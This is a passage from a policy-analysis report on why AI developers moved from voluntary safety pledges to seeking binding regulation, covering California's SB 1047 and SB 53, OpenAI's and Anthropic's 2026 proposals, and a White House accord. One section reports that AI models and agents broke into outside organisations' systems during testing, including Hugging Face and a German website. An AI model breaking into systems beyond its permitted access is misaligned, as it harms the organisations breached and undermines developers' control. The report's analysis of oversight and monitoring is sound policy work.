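| Troublesome state laws | Some | Few | None that AGA wanted Congress to override | None that AWWA cited |
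| A code already paid for | Yes | Yes | Yes, though less formal than ACC's | Not part of AWWA's case |
| An imminent stricter rule | Likely | Not at first | Possible but distant | Yes in 2023, not in 2025 |
| A chance to write the rules | Choice of methods | Yes | Already had influence over voluntary guidelines | Yes, under H.R. 2594 |
| Response | Asked for a mandate | Asked for a mandate | Resisted one | Fought the EPA's, backed its own |

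Paying for a voluntary code does not seem to be enough to make an industry association seek a law, because INGAA's members had committed to such a code and INGAA still did not ask for one. State laws do not seem necessary either, since utilities and AWWA both supported mandates without complaining about state laws. An imminent rule can move an association from resistance to conditional support, as it may have done with AGA, but NERC sought a law without that pressure.

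Influence over the rules distinguishes the cases better. All three industries that supported a mandate expected to draft it or to choose how to comply. Pipeline companies already had influence over TSA's guidelines, which carried no penalties, so before 2021 a mandate could only have made their position worse. An industry's support may have depended on whether a law would give it more say than it already had, or at least more than the likely alternative would.

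Four industries are too few to establish this. Five conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers at most four of them. Most of its entries are matters of degree and rely heavily on what trade associations chose to say in public. Influence is especially unhelpful for telling the industries apart, because almost any lobby will ask for it once it expects a rule, whatever its original motive.

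Pipelines and water also have a selection problem, because both industries drew attention through proposals to regulate them. Industries with voluntary codes that have never faced such a proposal would be a better comparison, but their trade associations have had little reason to tell Congress what they think of mandates.

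## AI developers between voluntary pledges and law, 2023 to 2025

Chemical makers and utilities followed voluntary codes for years before they asked for a law. Frontier AI developers reversed that order. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for a licensing system in May 2023, two months before the main developers made their first joint pledges to the government. Over the next two years, California's legislature considered bills that the developers could support or oppose, and their positions on those bills are better evidence of what they wanted than their testimony.

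### From licences to pledges

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked him what he would do, Altman said he would "form a new agency" that could grant and revoke such licences (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). He wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, 2023).

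A licence would have gone further than anything ACC or NERC had requested. DHS could order a chemical plant to close until it complied, but nobody needed DHS's permission to open one. A licence also keeps out anyone who cannot get it, and Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will seek this kind of barrier. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who did not share Altman's view, told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself.

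Congress created no licensing agency. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple a year later. One commitment concerned model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. American officials had warned that China might try to steal weights, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

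The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They would give access only to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", which they did not define.

Breaking these promises carried no set penalty. Three lawyers, Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), concluded in *Biden administration secures commitment* that probably nobody could enforce them directly, because they were neither statute nor regulation. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would first have to learn of the breach, and the White House had set up no monitoring. Responsible Care at least had an association that could expel a member, even if it never did.

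The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended to follow the pledges until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the sixteen signatories kept their commitments, using public evidence from before the end of 2024. It divides the commitments into thirty yes-or-no tests, three of them about model weights. The companies averaged 53 percent overall but 17 percent on weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on weights. The other five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

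These figures measure disclosure, which is a poor guide to security. A company that guards its weights well may have good reason not to explain how, and the weights pledge did not require it to. Some signatories did little or no model development, so the pledge hardly applied to them. But a developer could not have learned from the public record whether its rivals were spending as much on security as it was. Pipeline companies had been in a similar position before 2021, and their associations did not ask for a law.

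### Two California bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have turned developers' pledge to protect model weights into a legal duty. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to put reasonable protections in place against theft and misuse, and be able to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

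OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a state law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked Wiener to let the state punish companies for disasters they had caused, but not for poor precautions beforehand. After he accepted some of its amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them.

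Kwon's letter does not strictly contradict Altman's testimony, since Altman had asked for a federal agency. But SB 1047 would have bound OpenAI's main American rivals to the same precautions as OpenAI. A company that badly wanted its rivals to bear the same costs had something to gain from the bill, even if it preferred a federal one. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it cared more about other things, such as the cost of the duties or the risk of state lawsuits.

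Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. The framework must also describe how the company protects its models from theft or tampering, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. SB 53 requires disclosure but does not set a level of security that a developer must reach, and no official can reject a framework because its protections are weak.

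| | White House pledge (2023) | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect weights | Restrict access, watch for insider threats and store weights securely | Put reasonable protections in place before training | Describe the protections and follow the description |
| Companies covered | Those that signed | Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train | Developers with revenue of $500 million or more that train very large models |
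| Consequence of a breach | No set penalty | Lawsuit by the state, had the bill become law | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |

Because SB 53 makes developers answerable for their own promises, a company that promises strong defences against foreign spies can be fined for skipping some of them, while one that promises ordinary office security complies by providing it. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise little, much as DePasquale thought legal worries had kept ACC's standards vague. The published text may also reveal little about security, because companies can withhold details that would help an attacker.

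OpenAI lobbied against this weaker bill too. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it warned that state rules would burden small companies, writing, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The $500 million threshold in the enacted law exempts those teams from the framework requirement. A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

### Anthropic's argument for SB 53

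Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Two months earlier, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it had proposed something similar and argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods of evaluating models went out of date within months. ACC had also wanted enforceable duties that let companies choose their own methods. In both cases the companies had technical reasons for wanting flexibility and an interest in keeping officials out of their decisions.

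Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise practices that the company and other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. It argued that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

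Durbin had used the same phrase in 2005, but about companies that had never paid for security. Anthropic said that its main competitors already had similar practices but might abandon them, which is closer to Cook's complaint that competition had led utilities to break rules they used to follow.

An example shows why a company might want protection against this kind of backsliding. Suppose two developers each spend $50 million on precautions for a new model. If one drops its precautions, it saves that money and takes $30 million of sales from the other by releasing sooner. Dropping them also creates an expected loss of $40 million for each developer, because a disaster would damage the whole industry.

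If both developers keep their precautions, each bears a burden of $50 million. If only one drops them, its burden falls to $10 million and its rival's rises to $120 million. If both drop them, each bears $80 million. Each developer therefore does better by dropping its precautions, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept them than if both dropped them.

In this example, a penalty would need to exceed $40 million to remove the temptation. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small unless the state finds many violations, so the law must work mainly through publicity. Disclosure may be enough if customers, employees or investors would punish a developer for cutting its precautions. Otherwise, holding all developers to the same disclosure rules does little to equalize their spending on safety.

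SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and justify the change. After the law passed, Anthropic described the law's effect more narrowly, writing that it ensured commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The company also published a compliance framework that covered the protection of model weights, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages extreme risks, as a separate voluntary document.

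ACC's request was more demanding than SB 53 in one respect, because it included federal inspectors who would see security plans in confidence. SB 53 relies on the public to judge what companies disclose, but the public cannot inspect data centres. Disclosure works better for safety tests, whose results outsiders can compare, than for protecting model weights. Anthropic's claim that SB 53 formalised existing practice was plausible, but the law would not have shown Anthropic which competitors were neglecting security.

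Anthropic's endorsement of the law is ambiguous evidence about its motives. The company already published the documents the law requires, so it gave up little beyond the freedom to stop publishing them, and the endorsement does not prove much sincerity. But Anthropic also had little to gain if rivals were already publishing similar documents, unless it expected them to stop.

### The capture charge

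Critics attributed developers' requests for rules to self-interest. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few government-approved suppliers from start-ups and open models, whose weights anyone can download.

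Advocates of open models made similar complaints. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share such models, said that licensing AI training would concentrate power in a few companies. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulation that would give a handful of companies control of AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

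The charge rests on a two-step account of regulatory capture. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, campaigners first persuade lawmakers who know little about a new technology to focus on its potential harms. Industry lobbyists and experts can then shape the resulting rules to suit themselves, for instance by raising rivals' costs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the outcome. It argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

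Open models could suffer under such rules even if their developers were large. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, or monitor how they are used, so a licence that required continuing control over a model would rule out open release. LeCun's complaint was strongest against Altman's proposal, which could have included such a condition. It is weaker against SB 53's security duty, which concerns unreleased weights.

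The companies replied mainly by pointing to the scope of the rules they supported. Altman had limited his proposed licences to the most capable models, and Hassabis rejected LeCun's accusation. A week after Sacks's attack, Amodei said that Anthropic had deliberately supported an exemption for smaller companies, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that harming them would make no sense.

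Those alleging regulatory capture also had interests at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in companies that might have to comply with new rules, and Meta competed with OpenAI partly by releasing open models. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests. The accusations may still be true, but these interests are a reason to check them.

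### What researchers found about AI companies' influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One, a think-tank executive, said that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully. The other, an economist, thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

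The executive's reason had weakened by the time SB 53 became law, since several developers had substantial revenue by then. The economist's reason has held up better for companies trying to build the largest models, because writing a safety framework costs very little compared with training. It applies less clearly to companies that adapt existing models cheaply, which a broad licensing rule could have burdened.

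One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid further spending on compliance while their competitors have to adopt the same practices. This explanation fits Anthropic's support for SB 53. Such a law would level costs if the competitors had been saving money by being careless, but it would raise competitors' costs if they had found a cheaper way of being careful.

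The same research gives reasons to discount companies' public support for regulation. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support it in public are much less supportive in private. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and some experts thought that voluntary commitments set the agenda for later laws. SB 53 fits that concern, since it requires developers to publish the kind of documents that several of them had already designed for themselves.

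*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader idea of capture. It listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to disregard for existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape came next, in 15, and complaints about inconsistent rules appeared in 7.

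Those counts describe what journalists reported, and a quarter of the articles came from a set that Birhane and colleagues chose because it concerned capture. They did not claim to show that the companies' tactics changed any law. Still, both studies suggest that companies influence policy more often by resisting rules than by asking for strict ones. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and SB 53 fits this pattern better than it fits Andreessen's account.

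"Capture" covers two opposite complaints. Sacks meant that a company was obtaining too much regulation, while most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared too little. Birhane and colleagues also counted "ethics washing" as capture, meaning that a company presents itself as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. If supporting a law and opposing it can both be evidence of capture, the charge is nearly impossible to refute. Examining particular clauses is more useful, as it is with Yandle's theory.

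### How far the thresholds answer the charge

SB 53's full duties apply to developers that have at least $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). A start-up below the revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework, however capable its model. This exemption counters the simplest version of Sacks's charge, because a company trying to burden start-ups with paperwork would not want them exempt. Anthropic had suggested a lower revenue cutoff of about $100 million, but it had also called for exemptions for smaller developers and asked start-ups what the threshold should be.

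The exemption doesn't help companies just above the revenue threshold, and compliance could burden them more than their larger rivals. If it cost every covered developer $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05 percent for one earning $20 billion. The smaller company would have a reason to resent the rule, and another might hesitate to grow past the threshold. But a rule that mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety policies would probably cost much less than $10 million, so it would do little to hold back a rival that can already afford to train such models.

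Thresholds can also change. Anthropic called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that the law might miss some powerful models, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. A critic could see this as a way to bring smaller competitors under the law later, but it could equally be a sensible response to computing power being an imperfect measure of danger. There would be more reason for suspicion if Anthropic asked the state to lower the revenue threshold without evidence that smaller developers were dangerous.

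SB 53's revenue test is also a problem for the theory that Anthropic wanted to stop free riding. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a dangerous model, guard it badly and remain exempt from the framework requirement. Anthropic's July proposal had suggested an alternative test, about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, that would have covered such a laboratory. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without that test, accepting a law that covered its largest commercial competitors but could miss a careless newcomer.

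## OpenAI and Anthropic ask for mandatory rules, 2026

In 2025 Anthropic argued that, without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. In February 2026 it loosened one of its own commitments for a similar reason. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), made any pause depend on what other developers were doing.

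Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise when a competitor that has not contained the risk is close behind.

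Anthropic called this a "collective action problem". It argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

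In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might find the strongest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. To illustrate the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

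NERC's lawyer, David Cook, had told the Senate in 2001 that some utilities found breaking the rules cheaper than following them. Anthropic expected a similar temptation but wrote that the situation had "not yet arisen". It also changed its rule openly, while the utilities had broken rules that still applied to them. The revision is therefore good evidence that a developer would not promise to bear a large burden alone, and weaker evidence that any developer had already profited by cutting its precautions. Someone who had pushed for the change inside Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

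Each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards. The developers did not always cite competition as the reason. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly change the risk.

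Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could make developers less tempted to drop precautions, but only if they can see one another's precautions. In the earlier example of two developers, one cut its burden from $50 million to $10 million by dropping its precautions while the other kept its own. If the other noticed and immediately did the same, each would bear $80 million. If the chance of noticing is *p*, the first developer's expected burden is 10 + 70*p* million dollars, so keeping precautions is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent. Developers disclose very little about how they guard model weights, so the chance may well be lower. Inspectors would raise it, which gives a careful developer a reason to want them.

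### The requests, June to November

In early June, OpenAI published its proposal to Congress, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would require developers to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them.

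OpenAI proposed that companies use cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights. This is close to what it pledged at the White House in 2023 and, like that pledge, does not specify a level of protection. But OpenAI also proposed that certified outsiders periodically assess the security of the most advanced developers, which would give the duty more substance than California's SB 53 did.

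Anthropic (2026) went further the same month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A year earlier it had favoured disclosure and warned against rigid government standards. It now wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models, and wrote in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

Anthropic's proposed security requirement covered the whole development environment, including model weights, the computers that train and run models, and partners' access. A developer would have to protect these against outsiders and its own staff, in proportion to the harm a breach could do. It would describe its programme to the public in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. It would also have to attack its own defences regularly, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness it had found and how far it had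 fixed them. Like the American Chemistry Council (ACC) in 2005, Anthropic wanted companies to choose their own methods and show officials the results in confidence.

Anthropic proposed weaker enforcement for security than for other subjects. It suggested civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents, and a ban on misleading statements about compliance, but it listed no penalty for protecting model weights poorly. A developer could be fined for misdescribing its security, but perhaps not for the poor security itself, unless an evaluator judged that the weakness made the company's models a catastrophic risk.

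The penalties could be large enough to deter developers from cutting precautions. In the example of two developers, only a fine above $40 million removed the temptation. Anthropic wanted fines to rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. If the rate were 1 percent, a developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue would risk a $200 million fine.

Over the summer, both companies disclosed that their models had breached outside organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. Anthropic announced the same month that its models had hacked three companies, and it disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

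On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development and to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Developers already have a commercial reason to protect model weights, because a stolen model is a loss to them. They have less private incentive to monitor for and prevent break-ins at other organisations, because much of the damage falls on those organisations.

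In September OpenAI asked for national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that AI-accelerated research demanded "more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also repeated OpenAI's earlier request in California that companies be required to notify any organisation whose security their models had circumvented and whose systems or confidential information those models had materially accessed or damaged.

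Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for something more unusual that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Developers give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to make other frontier companies match it.
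- **Coordination among democracies:** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, much as the nuclear industry treated Three Mile Island as every operator's problem. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.

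| Request | Security content | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Protect unreleased weights, including from insiders | Frontier developers, with annual audits for large ones |
| Anthropic, June | Protect the whole development environment, test the defences and report to an agency | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
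| OpenAI, August | Monitor models and strengthen cybersecurity during development | Companies that SB 53 covers |
| OpenAI, September | Stronger cybersecurity, monitoring, and notice to breached organisations | The "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier |
| Amodei, September to November | Outside evaluators inside each company, and limits on the pace of development | Frontier developers |

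The June proposals came before the companies disclosed these breaches, so the breaches cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic first asked for federal rules. They better explain the monitoring and notification duties that OpenAI added in August and September.

### Would the rules level costs?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that most early commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint asked why the company had written it. OpenAI's possible motives are clearer in the August request, because the company had just described the burden of its own new safeguards. It said that stricter security for training and evaluating models had required "substantial engineering work" and considerable computing power, and had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

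A year earlier, OpenAI had argued against SB 53 by citing the cost to small companies. A wish to level costs would explain the reversal, since a company that resists a new expense has reason to want its competitors to pay it too once it has no choice. ACC had also asked for a law after spending heavily on its own Security Code. But the Hugging Face breach happened between OpenAI's two positions and could have changed both its costs and its view of the danger, so the timing fits either explanation.

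Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August request could create a regulatory "moat" because smaller developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which would slow them down. He also thought the protections might be necessary. His warning assumes that the rules would eventually reach smaller companies. Lehane answered the general concern by saying that frontier rules should not apply to start-ups or small developers and should avoid "entrenching incumbents". He added that the leading laboratories already set their own rules, so public standards would make power less concentrated.

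The thresholds mostly support Lehane. If California added OpenAI's duties to SB 53 without changing its scope, the new costs would fall only on the large developers that already have to publish frameworks, and a start-up below the revenue threshold would pay nothing. The costs would be highest for OpenAI's larger competitors that had not yet built comparable monitoring.

Anthropic's June proposal would cover more companies than SB 53 in two ways. It would include commercially successful developers whose largest models used between 10^25 operations and SB 53's threshold of 10^26. It would also bring back a spending test like the one Anthropic proposed in 2025 but did without when it endorsed SB 53. A company worried about free riders should want that test, because it would cover well-funded newcomers with few customers. A laboratory with a billion-dollar research budget is also clearly different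 from the early-stage teams that OpenAI described in 2025.

The burden could still be uneven among covered companies. Suppose the August duties required each developer to spend $100 million on engineering and use 5 percent of its computing power. The computing requirement grows with a company's research, so it gives large developers no advantage. The engineering cost, however, would be 0.5 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20 percent for one earning $500 million. Publishing a framework under SB 53 costs far less, so a threshold that seemed harmless for a disclosure law might discourage growth under a monitoring law. Kimura's concern is therefore most plausible for companies just above the threshold, though without figures from OpenAI it is impossible to say whether the engineering or the computing burden is larger.

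The delay caused by security work may matter more to AI developers than the expense. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar services to many of the same customers, so a developer that spends two extra months securing a model can lose sales to one that does not. A rule that imposed similar delays on both would remove that disadvantage. Amodei made nearly this argument when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The evidence that companies sought rules to put equal burdens on competitors is stronger here than it was for ACC, since many of the facilities that ACC wanted the law to cover did not compete with its members.

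A joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies. A limit that slowed everyone equally would preserve their lead, while a limit on only the most advanced models would let followers keep improving until they reached it, shrinking the lead. Amodei's September proposal, to limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress", could mean either. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competitors who agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law. Electric utilities had wanted similar legal protection when they asked to write reliability rules together.

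### What the companies would have to do differently

A company gives up little by asking for a rule it already follows. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* claimed that well-resourced laboratories already did everything on OpenAI's September list. The claim is largely right for disclosure and the protection of weights. Anthropic had described the framework it published under SB 53, which covers weight security, as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. OpenAI already had a voluntary Preparedness Framework and had added an overlapping *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to address legal requirements.

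The claim is weaker for monitoring. OpenAI complained of great cost and delays, so its safeguards were probably not long established, and Lehane wrote that the company was still developing its system for reporting incidents. The duty to notify breached organisations could also have constrained OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German website, and had kept it quiet. A notification law might have required OpenAI to tell the site's owner promptly, depending on how the agents got in.

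Anthropic's proposal would have reduced its own freedom mainly by adding outside scrutiny. The company's voluntary security plan consists of goals, and Anthropic said it would aim to achieve "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. Under its proposed law, an agency could ask for details of its security programme, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of its risk reports. But the law's requirement that security be "scaled to the consequences of compromise" was loose enough that Anthropic might have complied without doing anything new.

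ARI complained that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The complaint fits OpenAI's June blueprint well, because developers would decide for themselves whether to release a model after CAISI had evaluated it. It fits Anthropic's proposal less well, because one of the options Anthropic offered would let an agency seek to stop releases if the developer's own assessment or an independent evaluator found that a significant risk of catastrophe remained.

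OpenAI's support for state laws is weaker evidence of sincerity. It endorsed four more California bills in September, but the legislature had already passed them, so the endorsement helped less than it would have while legislators were still voting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the bills that same week. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and said it had changed its mind because of recent jumps in capability. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it in 2025.

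The Next Web also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backs it personally, as do the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman's donations are his own, so they do not contradict OpenAI's official position, but they suggest that OpenAI's leaders may not all want the same thing.

### Pressure from Washington and the September accord

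By September the companies also had reason to fear that the government would regulate them without legislation. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which ARI described as a de facto licensing scheme. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that a recent executive order also told agencies to create a voluntary system giving the government early access to powerful models. Written rules could make such interventions more predictable. OpenAI published its blueprint before the June restrictions, so the restrictions cannot explain its original request, but they may have made its September request more urgent.

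Other developers supported Amodei's essay less firmly than the headlines suggested. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace its progress and said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither endorsed the whole plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter but named nobody from Meta. It also reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown. A company takes little risk when it asks for a law that the president opposes, so Amodei's request is less revealing than his decision to let evaluators into Anthropic without a law requiring it.

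On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 pledges, did not sign. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

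Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- **Controls:** Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and tries to ensure that they do not gain access to other systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal checks:** A team inside the company tests whether those controls work.
- **External checks:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
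- **Board oversight:** An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord resembles Responsible Care after 2002 more than a mandate, because outsiders check the members but nobody can fine a company for falling short. It also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. In June Anthropic had warned that companies might seek out the least demanding evaluators. It had suggested that officials rate evaluators and assign some of them at random, but the accord it then signed doesn't include that safeguard.

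OpenAI and Anthropic may still have wanted a law when they signed the voluntary accord. Lehane had written three weeks earlier that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. Amodei had argued that companies should set standards together in the meantime because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Even so, the accord might make it easier for Congress to do nothing, as it had done after utilities formed NERC in the 1960s.

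Amodei's November essay is the best evidence that Anthropic considered the accord insufficient. He noted that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, then called for legislation that went well beyond it. Speed limits, if enforced, would constrain Anthropic, since its own models increasingly help build their successors. They would also constrain its rivals, so the proposal is consistent with both a sincere fear of the technology and a wish to avoid slowing down alone.

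### The planned share offerings

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when they made these requests. Anthropic filed a draft with the US securities regulator in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and published its framework the same month. Alberto noted that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as marketing before the offering, though he took its worries at face value.

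Talk of danger can be good publicity because it implies that the product is powerful, but investors value a company partly on its expected growth, and a chief executive who promises to slow down gives them a reason to pay less. Anthropic had also planned its policy proposals before the June filing. In February it set a goal of publishing a roadmap for regulation, and it later counted the *Advanced AI Framework* as meeting that goal. This does not rule out a commercial motive, since a company starts preparing for an offering long before it files, but it makes the timing less suspicious.

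The share offerings may matter more for what the companies want afterwards. Public shareholders could press managers to cut safety spending that competitors avoid, and managers can defend a legal obligation more easily than a voluntary expense. Utilities faced a similar problem once competition made it hard to recover reliability costs. A developer that sincerely wanted to keep its precautions would have more reason to ask for a law after selling shares than before.

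## State laws, federal bills and liability: the terms attached to AI developers' support, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for federal rules by the summer of 2026, but companies that ask for federal rules can want very different ones. In 2005, ACC's motives were clearer from the terms it listed than from its praise for regulation. For AI developers, the most revealing terms cover whether a federal law would stop states from going further, who could order a company to withdraw a model, and whether victims could still sue a company that had followed the rules.

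### The campaign against state laws

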